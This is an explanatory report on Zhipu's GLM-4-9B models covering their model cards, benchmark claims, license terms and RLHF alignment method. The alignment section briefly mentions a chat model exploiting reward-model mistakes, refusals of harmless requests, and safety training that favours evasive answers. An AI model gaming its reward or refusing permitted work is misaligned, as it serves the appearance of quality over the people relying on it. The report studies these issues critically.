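# GLM-4-9B (June 2024): Zhipu's Model Cards, License and Safety Claims

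## What did Zhipu release in June 2024, and what do the model cards say?

GLM-4-9B is a language model with about nine billion parameters, the numbers set in training that determine its output. The Beijing company Zhipu AI released it on June 5, 2024, together with a chat version, GLM-4-9B-Chat. Tang Jie and Li Juanzi founded Zhipu in 2019 as an offshoot of Tsinghua University, and since 2025 the company has called itself Z.ai outside China. Zhipu published the models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, under THUDM, an account of Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. The account is now named zai-org.

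Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without sending data to Zhipu. The cards call them "open-source", a term that implies fewer restrictions than Zhipu's own license, which requires commercial users to register. Zhipu cannot monitor or disable downloaded copies, so the documents that accompany the download are the obvious place to tell users about limits and risks.

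A base model such as GLM-4-9B continues text, so when given a question it may answer it or write more questions. Developers turn a base model into a chat model by training it further on example conversations and on human judgments about which answers are better. Zhipu made GLM-4-9B-Chat this way.

A model card is a document that describes a model to its users. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, proposing that developers publish a one- to two-page record with every trained model so that people could judge whether it suited their purpose. On Hugging Face, the card is the README file on the model's front page, and the site keeps dated past versions.

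### The release and the report

*GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), a later README for Zhipu's GitHub repository, lists the June models with their context lengths, the amount of text each can handle at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). GLM-4-9B handles about 8,000 tokens, GLM-4-9B-Chat 128,000, and GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M a million, or roughly two million Chinese characters. The fourth model, GLM-4V-9B, also accepts images and has a limit of about 8,000 tokens. Two more entries under the same date have the suffix HF. They require a newer release of the Transformers software library than the one Zhipu was using in July 2024, so they must have been added later.

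The technical report, *ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), followed on June 18. It covers the whole family of models and includes some details that would have belonged on a model card. The team pre-trained GLM-4-9B on about ten trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English, with a small share from 24 other languages. They then gave it the same post-training, with the same data, as GLM-4 (0520), the larger model that Zhipu offers only as a paid service. Readers of the cards had none of this information for the first 13 days. The citation section in the English version of Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-9B-Chat* from June 6 lists only two papers, both from 2022 and on earlier GLM models.

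### The cards, part by part

The English card for the base model, Zhipu AI's *glm-4-9b-hf*, has only a one-paragraph introduction, a table of six tests, a line on the 8K limit, sample code, a license link and a citation. The Chinese card in the original repository, Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-9B* (2024), has the same table. Much of the introduction is about other models. The web browsing, code execution and 128K context it mentions are features of GLM-4-9B-Chat. Zhipu also says that GLM-4V-9B outperforms GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Qwen-VL-Max and Claude 3 Opus on various tests with images, but gives no figures for this on the card.

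The current Chinese card for the chat model, Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-9B-Chat* (2024), follows the same plan and adds results for long texts, other languages and the use of software tools. On both cards, Zhipu compares its models with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model of similar size from Meta, whose chat version is called Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The scores below come from the two cards, except the chat model's GPQA score, which is from Zeng and colleagues.

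| Test | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 66.6 | 68.4 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| C-Eval (exam questions in Chinese) | 51.2 | 51.3 | 77.1 | 75.6 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 45.8 | 79.6 | 84.0 | 79.6 |
| MATH (competition problems) | – | 30.0 | 30.4 | 50.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | – | 62.2 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
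| GPQA (graduate-level science) | – | 34.2 | 34.3 | 28.8 |

The base model's 38-point lead over Llama-3-8B on GSM8K overstates its advantage. In the June README on GitHub, Zhipu noted that the model's pre-training had included instruction data (examples of tasks with their answers) and that it had added Llama-3-8B-Instruct to the table for this reason. GLM-4-9B is therefore not a pure base model, and the Instruct version is the fairer comparison. Against the Instruct version, GLM-4-9B's lead shrinks to 4.4 points on GSM8K and nearly disappears on MATH and GPQA, but it still leads by 6.3 points on MMLU and by a very large margin on C-Eval. The base card includes the Instruct row but omits the explanation.

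GLM-4-9B-Chat scores well above Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH (50.6 against 30.0) and ties with it on GSM8K. It leads only slightly on IFEval (69.0 against 68.58), a test of whether a model follows instructions such as ending an email with a given phrase. Its lead is clearer on NaturalCodeBench, a set of programming requests from real users (32.2 against 24.7), and modest on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (8.35 against 8.00).

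On GPQA, the chat model scores 28.8, well below the 34.2 that Zhipu lists for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the base card. The two numbers come from different tables and perhaps from different test settings, so the exact gap may be off. GPQA is the only test in these documents on which the chat model trails Llama, and Zhipu left it off the Chat card.

The remaining parts of the Chat card are more favorable, with some catches:

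- **Tool use.** On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right piece of software in the right way, GLM-4-9B-Chat gets 81.00. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets 58.88 and GPT-4 Turbo 81.24. Much of the lead over Llama comes from recognizing when none of the available functions fits the request (87.92 against 45.83).
- **Other languages.** The chat model beats Llama-3-8B-Instruct on all six multilingual datasets, by about 4 to 11 points. Zhipu advertises support for 26 languages. But Zeng and colleagues aligned the GLM-4 models primarily for Chinese and English, and those are the only two languages in the card's own metadata. The card has no warning that the model may behave differently in the other 24.
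- **Long texts.** Zhipu shows a picture of a "needle in a haystack" test, in which the model has to find a detail hidden in a long text. The test ran at a length of one million tokens, eight times what this model supports, so the picture presumably belongs to GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M. A second picture shows results on LongBench-Chat, a test of work with long documents. For GLM-4-9B-Chat, Zeng and colleagues report 76.8 in English and 79.0 in Chinese, against 85.0 and 82.1 for the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo.

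Nearly all of these figures are Zhipu's own, and the cards omit the settings that another laboratory would need to repeat the tests. The report gives a little more detail. On GSM8K and MATH, Zeng and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning before answering. The report's IFEval table appears to contain a copying error, since the four English scores for GLM-4-9B-Chat are identical to the four Chinese ones, to the decimal.

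### What the cards leave out

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine headings for a model card. Zhipu's two cards cover them as follows.

| Proposed heading | What the two GLM cards contain |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, version, license and paper; no training date or architecture |
| Intended use | A list of abilities; no intended uses or users, and no out-of-scope uses |
| Factors (conditions that may affect performance) | Language, on the Chat card only |
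| Metrics | Names of tests, without reasons for choosing them |
| Evaluation data | Names of public datasets |
| Training data | Nothing |
| Quantitative analyses | Overall scores, with no breakdown by groups of people |
| Ethical considerations | Nothing |
| Caveats and recommendations | Advice on installation and, on the Chat card, on memory |

Some of these gaps are easy to excuse. Mitchell and colleagues allowed developers to adapt the list and accepted that some may be unable to describe their training data. Their two worked examples were detectors of smiling faces and toxic comments. Developers have an obvious reason to break down a face detector's results by age and sex, but it is much less clear how they would do this for a general chatbot.

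The omission of intended use is harder to excuse. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define it as broadly or narrowly as they like, so Zhipu could have stated in two sentences what the model is for and what nobody should rely on it for. The same goes for limitations, which belong under the last heading of Mitchell and colleagues' template. Zhipu warns users only that the model "will not run properly" if they install the wrong software versions.

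Zhipu updated the Chat card after launch but added no section on risks and no safety result for the 9B model. The July 2024 update pointed readers to an article on long texts, and the August and November updates were about software versions. Zhipu also replaced the old citations with the ChatGLM report.

Zhipu had given more safety guidance for its previous generation of models, the 2023 *ChatGLM3* series, which included ChatGLM3-6B. In the README, which survives in a copy on the Chinese code platform OpenI, the company asked developers not to use the models for purposes that might "harm the nation and society" or for any service that had not gone through a safety assessment and filing. It also warned that because the model was small and its answers partly random, their accuracy "cannot be guaranteed", and that users could easily mislead the model. Zhipu disclaimed liability for data security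 problems, "public opinion risks" and misuse.

This warning is partly a legal disclaimer that protects Zhipu at least as much as the user, and it contains no test results. But readers learned from it that the model makes things up and is swayed by leading prompts, which is true of small language models in general and worth knowing before building a product on one. GLM-4-9B-Chat is 50% larger than ChatGLM3-6B and much better on most tests, but its scores give no reason to think the warning had become unnecessary.

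### How the Chat card changed

On June 7, 2024, Zhipu AI's Chinese model card for *GLM-4-9B-Chat* said that both models showed outstanding performance surpassing Llama-3-8B. The current version says only "较高的性能", or "fairly high performance". The edit history shows that Zhipu probably did not choose the weaker wording to back away from its earlier claim.

The model card for THUDM's *glm-4-9b-chat* dates from June 4, according to the repository's commit history (its record of dated edits). The card already contained the phrase "fairly high performance" when Zhipu AI edited it on June 5, and the edit left that wording unchanged. A stronger claim had appeared by June 6, apparently in the commit that also introduced the English card, which claims "superior performance beyond Llama-3-8B". The stronger claim was still there on June 7, when Zhipu merged a small change that Hugging Face user xianbao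 (2024) had proposed in *Update README.md*.

The mild wording seems to have returned by July 16. An edit to Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-9B-Chat* that day shows the introduction with its June 5 line breaks instead of the June 7 ones, and a line of metadata that was there on June 7 is missing. Most likely, somebody pasted an older copy of the file over the newer one. Zhipu did not withdraw the claim everywhere, because the base model's card still includes it and applies it to GLM-4-9B-Chat by name. Zhipu AI's *GLM-4-9B-Chat-1M* (2024), the card for the long-context version, has the mild wording.

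Two numbers on the Chat card also differ from those in the June repository on GitHub. The first is the score on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test of answer quality, which is 6.61 on the card and 7.01 in the repository. The two scores come from different versions of the test. On June 5 Zhipu renamed the column "AlignBench-v2", while Zeng and colleagues report 7.01 on AlignBench-v1.1. The lower score is therefore neither a correction nor evidence of a decline, and it can't be compared with the scores of other models in their report.

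The second looks like a simple mistake. The card lists ChatGLM3-6B's MMLU score as 66.4, but the repository lists it as 61.4. Zeng and colleagues and the ChatGLM3 README also give 61.4, for the base version of that model. The card's other scores for ChatGLM3-6B on exam questions, mathematics and HumanEval match the base version's exactly, so Zhipu seems to have copied the base model's results into the chat model's row and mistyped one digit. The row has not changed since June 5, 2024. If anything, the error hurts Zhipu, because it cuts the new model's apparent gain on MMLU from 11 points to 6.

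## What does the license allow, and what does it require?

Both cards link to the terms of use, *The glm-4-9b License*, which Zhipu wrote in Chinese with an English version below. Academic researchers may use the weights for free, and so may companies that register on a web form. Anyone who distributes the model or builds a product on it must display a credit to GLM-4. Zhipu bans some uses and can withdraw its permission.

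### The terms

The license covers only the model's parameters. The code in Zhipu's GitHub repository is under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. The licensor of the parameters is the "glm-4-9b Model Team", an odd choice because a team is not a company or a university. Zhipu AI's name appears only in the rules on distribution, credit and naming, next to THUDM's, and the license ends with a contact address at zhipuai.cn.

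The copyright license is worldwide and free of charge, but users can't transfer or sublicense it. Zhipu can revoke it, and the terms specify no grounds, notice period or procedure for doing so. A company that kept using the model after a revocation would be doing so without permission. How much that matters depends partly on whether copyright protects model parameters, which is unsettled.

The license makes the model free for academic research with no further steps, and free for commercial use after registration. It doesn't list what the registration form asks for or give grounds on which Zhipu could refuse a company. The Chinese word for registration, 登记, means entering something in a record, and the next sentence of the license gives registered users permission without requiring approval. On the wording alone, then, a company only has to complete the form to get permission for commercial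 use. In practice, Zhipu runs the form and can revoke any license, so it could still refuse or withdraw permission.

Zhipu does not enforce the registration rule technically. A short command on the model's Hugging Face page downloads and loads the weights without registration. Zhipu therefore learns only about the companies that choose to register, and the license has no stated penalty for those that don't.

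Anyone who distributes the model, a derivative of it or a product that uses it must include a copy of the license with any GLM-4 materials they pass on. They must prominently display "Built with glm-4" on a website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. Anyone who uses GLM-4 materials to create or improve another AI model, and then releases that model, must also start its name with "glm-4".

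The license prohibits using or modifying the model for military or illegal purposes. It also prohibits using the model to endanger national security and unity, the public interest or public order, or to infringe other people's trade secrets, intellectual property, reputation, portrait rights or property. Users must also follow the laws and ethical standards of the place where they use it. Zhipu defines none of these terms. "National unity" in particular is a broad phrase in Chinese politics, and a user abroad has little way of knowing what a Beijing court would count as endangering it.

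Zhipu did not include the ChatGLM3 README's request that services first complete a safety assessment and filing. The duty to follow local law may still require both for a service offered in China.

In the remaining sections, Zhipu supplies the model "as is" and disclaims any warranty, including any warranty that it doesn't infringe others' rights. If a publisher showed that the training data had included its books unlawfully, a company using the model could not claim compensation from Zhipu. Chinese law governs the license, and disputes go to the People's Court of Haidian District in Beijing. Zhipu says it may update the license to a "more comprehensive version" but doesn't say whether an update would bind people who already have the model.

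### A worked example

Suppose a company fine-tunes GLM-4-9B-Chat (trains it further) on legal contracts, sells online access to the new model, and later publishes its weights.

1. The company should register before it starts training. Zhipu requires registration for use with a commercial purpose, and building a product to sell presumably counts. There is no fee.
2. It needs a name for the new model that begins with "glm-4", such as "glm-4-contracts". The rule applies to models that are distributed or available to others, so the company can call an internal prototype whatever it likes.
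3. When it starts selling access, it has to display "Built with glm-4" in one of the listed places. Customers who only send in contracts and get answers back never receive any of Zhipu's files, so the company arguably doesn't owe them a copy of the license. Zhipu doesn't require it to pass the bans on to customers either. But a military customer could put the company itself in breach, so it would be wise to repeat the bans in its own terms of service.
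4. When it publishes the weights, it must include the copyright notice and the license, and keep the credit and the name. It can't release the weights under a more permissive license, because it has no right to sublicense Zhipu's part. People who download the new model would need Zhipu's permission for that part, and those with a commercial purpose would have to register themselves.

Zhipu does not require the company to publish anything, reveal its training data, or test whether the fine-tuned model is safe. These terms are light for a small company. The main risk is that its product depends on a license with no fixed duration.

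### Errors and gaps in the text

The first English version of the license called it both "irrevocable" and "revocable", and "photo-free" where Zhipu meant royalty-free. "Irrevocable" had replaced "non-transferable", so the early English text also lacked the ban on transferring the license. Hugging Face's *The glm-4-9b License* records Zhipu's correction in the base model's repository, which THUDM's commit history dates to June 8, 2024, four days after the first commit. The edit changed one English line and left the Chinese text unchanged, so Chinese readers had the right terms from the start.

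Hugging Face also has a record of the same correction for the vision model, GLM-4V-9B. It is less clear whether Zhipu corrected the license in the chat model's repository. The license history on one of that repository's side branches, which THUDM's page labels as belonging to a proposed change, contains only the first commit of June 4. Such a branch can lag behind the main one, so Zhipu may well have fixed the main copy. If not, the contradiction still affects the model that most people would want to use.

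The correction left other problems. In the Chinese text, the naming rule applies to people who use GLM-4 materials to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model. The English has "operate" instead of "fine-tune". That makes little difference to someone who fine-tunes GLM-4-9B, since "train" covers it. But read literally, the English could oblige a developer to rename an unrelated model just because GLM-4-9B helps to run it, for example by screening its inputs. Zhipu did not specify which language prevails. Because the license is governed by Chinese law and sends disputes to a Beijing court, the Chinese text seems the safer guide, but many of the model's users can't read it.

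The English registration rule is also garbled. The line about commercial users ends with "please do so here", and "Complete registration" begins the next line, so the first line seems to mean that they should use the model by following the link. The intended meaning is easy to guess, but a company's lawyer would prefer not to rely on a guess.

A bigger gap is that the license has no rule for users who are neither academics nor businesses, such as a hobbyist who runs the model at home, a charity that translates leaflets with it, or a city office that summarizes letters. The license most likely lets them use the model for free without registering, because the general grant is not limited to researchers and companies, and Zhipu asks only commercial users to register. Zhipu could have settled the point by writing "non-commercial use" instead of "academic research".

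### The dispute over "open source"

Zhipu calls GLM-4-9B an open-source model on its cards and in the license. The best-known standard for that term is the Open Source Definition, maintained by the nonprofit Open Source Initiative. Under the definition, a license may not restrict anyone from using the software in a particular field, and business is one of the examples given. Zhipu's ban on military use breaks this rule. The registration requirement also conflicts with it, because it applies to business use but not academic use.

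A GitHub user had already raised this objection to ChatGLM3, arguing that Zhipu was wrong to present the model as open source when its proprietary license restricted users' freedom. The user cited the Open Source Definition and the Open Source Initiative's earlier criticism of Meta for doing the same with Llama 2. The user urged Zhipu to adopt a free license, as Alibaba and Microsoft had for some of their models, and predicted that ChatGLM3 would not be widely used otherwise.

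The complaint was right about the definition, and it also applies to GLM-4-9B. In Zhipu's defense, many AI companies used "open source" loosely for any model that people could download, and Zhipu did not hide its terms. The license states the registration rule in the sentence after the one that uses the phrase "open source models". The phrase is most likely to mislead people who read only the model card and assume they can put the model in a product without asking anyone.

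Zhipu still uses "open-weights" and "open-source" interchangeably. In its 2026 model card, *GLM-5.3*, the company calls the model the most capable "open-weights" model for coding, then claims in the next sentence the best "open-source" results on public tests.

### Zhipu's earlier licenses

Much of the GLM-4-9B license comes from the license for GLM-130B, a much larger model. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026), a newsletter article with a history of the series, dates that model to August 2022. The earlier license, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *GLM-130B License*, has the same six sections and disclaimers and names the same court, but it permits only non-commercial research and bans commercial, military and illegal use.

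Zhipu removed the commercial ban for its small chat models in 2023. Hugging Face's *The ChatGLM-6B License* shows the change to the first model's license, which now prohibits use for "any military, or illegal purposes". Zhipu noted in the same edit that these terms did not extend to ChatGLM2-6B. It changed that model's license separately and added a Chinese version, as Hugging Face's *The ChatGLM2-6B License* shows. Neither grant has a registration condition, so on this point the GLM-4-9B license is stricter on paper than its predecessors.

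The English wording of the bans also changed between 2023 and 2024. The older licenses prohibit acts that may undermine "China's national security and national unity". The GLM-4-9B license omits "China's", so a reader in another country might think the clause refers to their own. Zhipu also replaced a general reference to the rights of human beings with the list of trade secrets, reputation and so on, which protects companies as well as people.

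The credit and naming rules were new, and they closely follow Meta's license for Llama 3, published in April 2024. Meta required "Built with Meta Llama 3" on a product's website, interface or documentation, and "Llama 3" at the start of a derived model's name. Zhipu lists the same places for the credit in the same order. Meta's "about page" is 关于页面, the equivalent term, in Zhipu's Chinese text, but "related page" in its English text. Somebody probably translated Meta's clause into Chinese and then back into English, which would also explain why "distributed" became "assigned".

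Zhipu's license omits two of the stricter terms in Meta's Llama 3 license. Meta required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license, and it prohibited using Llama 3 or its output to improve other language models. Zhipu lets users improve other models with GLM-4-9B or its output, as long as the new model's name starts with "glm-4". Unlike Meta, it asks every commercial user to register.

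### MIT, and the license for GLM-5.3

Zhipu later switched to the MIT license, a short text that lets anyone use, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, give MIT as the license for "GLM-5.2 and earlier", but that is too broad because it can't include GLM-4-9B or earlier models. The switch probably came in 2025. Brand and Lambert say that many Chinese developers adopted MIT or Apache 2.0 that year, after their competitor DeepSeek had moved to MIT with its R1 model. Zhipu has not made this change for GLM-4-9B, whose page still has the 2024 license.

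In August 2026 the company, by then called Z.ai abroad, returned to using its own license for GLM-5.3. It had announced the model on August 14 but withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting such flaws, up from 24.4 for GLM-5.2.

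The new license follows the MIT text almost word for word, as the Italian firm noze explains in *GLM-5.3*, but adds one condition, which Brand and Lambert quote in full. The condition applies to a company if the company or any affiliate runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. Such a company must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model for any commercial purpose. Z.ai "reasonably" determines the scope and method of the review.

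A "Model as a Service" business lets outsiders run or fine-tune a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. Noze points out that the definition excludes products in which the model powers a specific feature, and services that only forward requests to a model hosted elsewhere. But the condition covers "any commercial purpose". Read literally, it means that a large cloud company that hosts other developers' models would need the review even to put GLM-5.3 in its own email program.

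Brand and Lambert criticize the drafting of this license too. Z.ai does not define "affiliates", but the Chinese text uses 关联方, a term defined in Chinese law. As with GLM-4-9B, the rule is clearer in the Chinese version than in the English one.

The condition is also a narrow security measure. A criminal group can download GLM-5.3 without any review, and *GLM-5.3* (2026), Hugging Face's record of the repository, lists no access restriction. Z.ai might answer that checking the largest hosts' safeguards is worthwhile because those hosts could reach the most people. But revenue is a poor measure of how carefully a host screens its customers, and smaller hosts face no check. The clause may have as much to do with Z.ai's bargaining position toward the big cloud companies as with security.

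The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash does not have this condition; Z.ai released it under the MIT License, according to the company's announcement, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*. By September 2, noze had counted 441,348 downloads of Flash and 94,403 of GLM-5.3.

| Model | Commercial use | Main other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-130B | Banned | No military or illegal use |
| ChatGLM-6B and ChatGLM2-6B, after the 2023 changes | Allowed | No military or illegal use |
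| GLM-4-9B | Allowed after registration | No military or illegal use; "Built with glm-4"; "glm-4" in names |
| GLM-5.2 | Allowed | Keep the MIT notice |
| GLM-5.3 | Allowed, with a security review for the largest model-hosting businesses | Otherwise close to MIT |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Allowed | Keep the MIT notice |

Other Chinese developers have also tightened their terms in 2026. According to Brand and Lambert, anyone who sells hosting or fine-tuning of Kimi K3 needs a commercial agreement with its developer, and MiniMax requires one for its M3 model above a revenue threshold. Google and Meta have loosened their terms by adopting Apache 2.0. Most businesses still have fewer obligations under GLM-5.3's license than under the license for GLM-4-9B, a far weaker model, because GLM-5.3's doesn't require them to register, display a credit or choose a particular name.

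## How were the models aligned, and what does the report claim for the result?

Zhipu AI calls GLM-4-9B-Chat the "human preference-aligned version" of GLM-4-9B on its English model card but doesn't explain there what the alignment involved. Zeng and colleagues describe it briefly in their report, and an earlier paper from the same team describes the method in much more detail. The team mostly uses "alignment" to mean training a model to understand what people want, follow instructions and hold a conversation. Alignment also includes safety, but safety makes up only a small part of the published results.

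### The two main stages

The first stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example prompts paired with good answers. The second, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgments of answers to train the model to give the kind they prefer.

For SFT, Zeng and colleagues found it vital to use real human prompts and interactions instead of templates or model-written responses, but they give no experiment to support this. (A template turns an existing dataset into prompts by putting the same phrase before every item.) They still use some model-written text, since one of their listed techniques has the model generate its own bad answers for training.

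Zhipu's developers wrote most of the examples for the first ChatGLM models. For later models, Zhipu combined data from in-house annotators with data bought from other companies. The annotators scored answers on safety, factuality, relevance, helpfulness and "human preferences", which presumably means overall appeal.

Zeng and colleagues report that SFT achieved most of the alignment and that RLHF helped with the remaining problems. They list these as "response rejection" (most likely refusals of harmless requests), unsafe answers, answers that mix Chinese and English, and conversations that lose coherence over several turns.

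GLM-4-9B had the same post-training as GLM-4 (0520), but a smaller model can learn less from the same examples, so the larger model's results don't automatically apply to GLM-4-9B, the model people can download.

### Training a reward model

*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the RLHF system behind Zhipu's ChatGLM service. All 11 authors also belong to Team GLM, which wrote the ChatGLM report. Their experiments used ChatGLM3-6B and an older ChatGLM with 32 billion parameters, so the results below are for predecessors of GLM-4-9B-Chat. Zhipu may have changed the method since.

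The team first removed prompts that were unclear or impossible to answer, such as a request for tomorrow's winning lottery number. Annotators then saw a prompt with two answers and chose the better one, judging both helpfulness and safety. Unexpected mixing of Chinese and English counted against helpfulness. Safety covered harmful and toxic content and anything that could provoke controversy, so an accurate answer about a disputed political question could be rejected in favor of an evasive one.

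The team collected 221,866 comparisons and trained a reward model on them. This is a copy of the SFT model that learns to give any answer a single score, as a stand-in for a human judge. For one comparison, the main part of its training loss is

$$-\log \sigma(r_w - r_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the answer that the annotator preferred and $r_l$ the score of the other one. The function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that the annotator would prefer the first answer.

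Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer a 2 and the other a 1. The predicted probability is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be about 0.27 and the loss about 1.31. Training lowers the average loss, which teaches the reward model to score preferred answers higher.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same loss as 2 and 1. The team found that the scores fluctuated a lot during training, so they added a penalty equal to the sum of the two squared scores. The penalty is 5 for scores of 2 and 1, but 0.5 for scores of 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same gap.

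Another problem is that people tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Hou and colleagues grouped the comparisons by how much the two answers differed in length, then balanced each group so that the longer answer won about as often as it lost.

The reward model had no separate score for safety. If an annotator preferred a slightly risky answer because it was much more useful, the model would learn from that choice like any other. It also predicted human preferences only roughly. On test comparisons, the 32B version matched human preferences 65% of the time and the 6B version 59%, while guessing would give 50%. Meta's reward model for Llama 2 70B reached about 64% on a different test set, so Zhipu's result was normal for the time.

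### PPO and DPO

Hou and colleagues tried two ways to train the chat model on these preferences. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats for several hundred rounds. A penalty grows as the chat model moves away from the SFT model, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

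The team also subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt from each answer's score, because some kinds of task get higher scores than others. If typical stories scored 3 and typical math solutions 0, a dull story would get a higher reward than an excellent proof. After the subtraction, the reward measures only how much better an answer scores than the reference.

RLHF had side effects. After SFT the model correctly called itself ChatGLM, but after RLHF it called itself "an AI assistant" and sometimes produced invalid JSON, a data format read by other software. The team countered this by mixing a small number of SFT examples into the RLHF training.

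Direct preference optimization (DPO) is simpler than PPO because the chat model learns from fixed pairs of answers instead of generating new ones during training. This saves a lot of computing, since generating answers took up more than 80% of PPO's training time. DPO raises the probability of the better answer in each pair, relative to the SFT model, and lowers that of the worse one. The standard method needs no reward model, but Hou and colleagues used theirs to choose the pairs.

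### How much RLHF helped

The table shows scores out of 10 on AlignBench, the Chinese test of answer quality, with the average length of the answers.

| Model | Training | AlignBench | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | SFT only | 4.58 | 255 |
| | SFT and DPO | 4.80 | 428 |
| | SFT and PPO | 4.90 | 237 |
| ChatGLM-32B | SFT only | 6.37 | 306 |
| | SFT and DPO | 6.68 | 411 |
| | SFT and PPO | 6.75 | 380 |

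Most of the answers became longer despite the length correction. GPT-4, which scores AlignBench, tends to favor long answers, and Hou and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain in creative writing. Length can't be the whole explanation, because the 6B model gained 0.32 points even though PPO made its answers slightly shorter. Hou and colleagues write that every model's answers grew longer, but their table shows this exception.

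They also had people compare the 32B model's answers to 400 Chinese prompts before and after PPO. The PPO version won 30% of the time, the SFT version won 15%, and the rest were ties. The "15% more wins" in the abstract is the difference between the two. The gain was largest in creative writing (40% against 8%) and negligible in math (16% against 14%, a difference of one prompt in 50).

This is decent evidence that RLHF made the answers more appealing. Hou and colleagues also say it made them safer, but they report no safety test. Neither AlignBench nor the human comparison has a safety category.

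### What AlignBench measures

Zeng and colleagues report AlignBench scores under the heading "Evaluation of Alignment". The test, which Liu, Lei and colleagues introduced in *AlignBench* (2023), has 683 Chinese queries in eight categories. They took queries from an online chat service and from researchers, screened them to be "safe and insensitive", and discarded the easier half. GPT-4 drafted a reference answer to each query and people corrected it. GPT-4 grades each of a model's answers from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the reference, which counts as an 8.

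A model can therefore get an excellent score without having to refuse a dangerous request. The results below are for version 1.1 of the test.

| Category | Queries | GLM-4-9B-Chat | GLM-4 (0520) | GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 112 | 7.00 | 7.89 | 8.32 |
| Logical reasoning | 92 | 6.01 | 7.95 | 7.67 |
| Basic language tasks | 68 | 6.69 | 8.00 | 7.60 |
| Chinese understanding | 58 | 7.26 | 7.86 | 7.57 |
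| Open-ended questions | 38 | 7.97 | 8.11 | 8.37 |
| Writing | 75 | 7.59 | 8.04 | 7.75 |
| Role play | 116 | 8.10 | 8.06 | 8.18 |
| Professional knowledge | 124 | 7.52 | 8.47 | 8.59 |
| Overall | 683 | 7.01 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The overall score is the average of two numbers, one for math and logic and one for the other six categories, so math and logic make up half of the "alignment" score with only 30% of the queries. GLM-4-9B-Chat does about as well as the larger model in role play and open-ended questions. Most of the gap between them is in logic, basic language tasks, professional knowledge and math. The smaller model's lower score, 7.01 against 8.00, therefore mainly reflects weaker capability rather than worse behavior.

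The same problem affects similar tests in English. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models and found a 78.7% correlation between general capability and scores on MT-Bench, the conversation test whose grading method AlignBench adapts. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues didn't include AlignBench, but it probably behaves similarly because it contains so much math and logic.

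Zeng and colleagues are inconsistent about how GLM-4 (0520) compares with GPT-4 Turbo on AlignBench. They say in the introduction that it "matches" GPT-4 Turbo, but in the results section that it outperforms it. "Matches" is the fair description. In their table, GLM-4 clearly leads the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo (7.90) but ties with the April 2024 version, and recalculating from the category scores leaves a difference of less than 0.01. They also say that GLM-4 "significantly" outperforms the other models in logic and language understanding, but its lead over the best competitor is 0.18 points in logic and 0.06 in basic language tasks.

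Zhipu also helped to write AlignBench. Zeng and colleagues disclose that their team developed it. Going by their names, 11 of its 18 authors belong to Team GLM, including the first author, Xiao Liu, and both corresponding authors, Yuxiao Dong and Jie Tang. Liu and colleagues don't name the chat service that supplied queries, but it may well have been Zhipu's own. If so, the test would favor a model trained for that service's users.

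There is no sign that Zhipu rigged the test. The queries and code are public, and Liu and colleagues say that competitors such as Qwen and DeepSeek have used it. They also warn that models used as judges can favor their own answers, which would help GPT-4, the judge here, rather than GLM-4. In their check, GPT-4 agreed with human raters on about 75% of answer pairs, excluding ties, and ranked the models almost exactly as people did. The test is good enough to show that GLM-4-9B-Chat writes useful Chinese answers for its size, but not to rank models that differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

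### The duplicated IFEval scores

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which needs no judge because a program can check each of its 25 types of instruction, such as writing more than 400 words. Zeng and colleagues used the English original and their own Chinese translation, and reported four scores for each.

Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if the model follows every instruction in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each instruction separately. Both have a strict and a loose version. In an example from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), a response that puts "Sure, here is the answer:" before correctly formatted JSON fails the strict check but passes the loose one.

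GLM-4-9B-Chat's scores are identical in English and Chinese, at 69.0 (strict) and 73.0 (loose) for prompts, and 77.2 (strict) and 80.3 (loose) for instructions. This is very unlikely to be a real match, because the Chinese version of the test omits some instructions, such as those about capital letters, and every other model in the table scores lower in Chinese on all four measures. GLM-4 (0520), for instance, falls from 79.1 to 71.9 on strict prompt-level accuracy.

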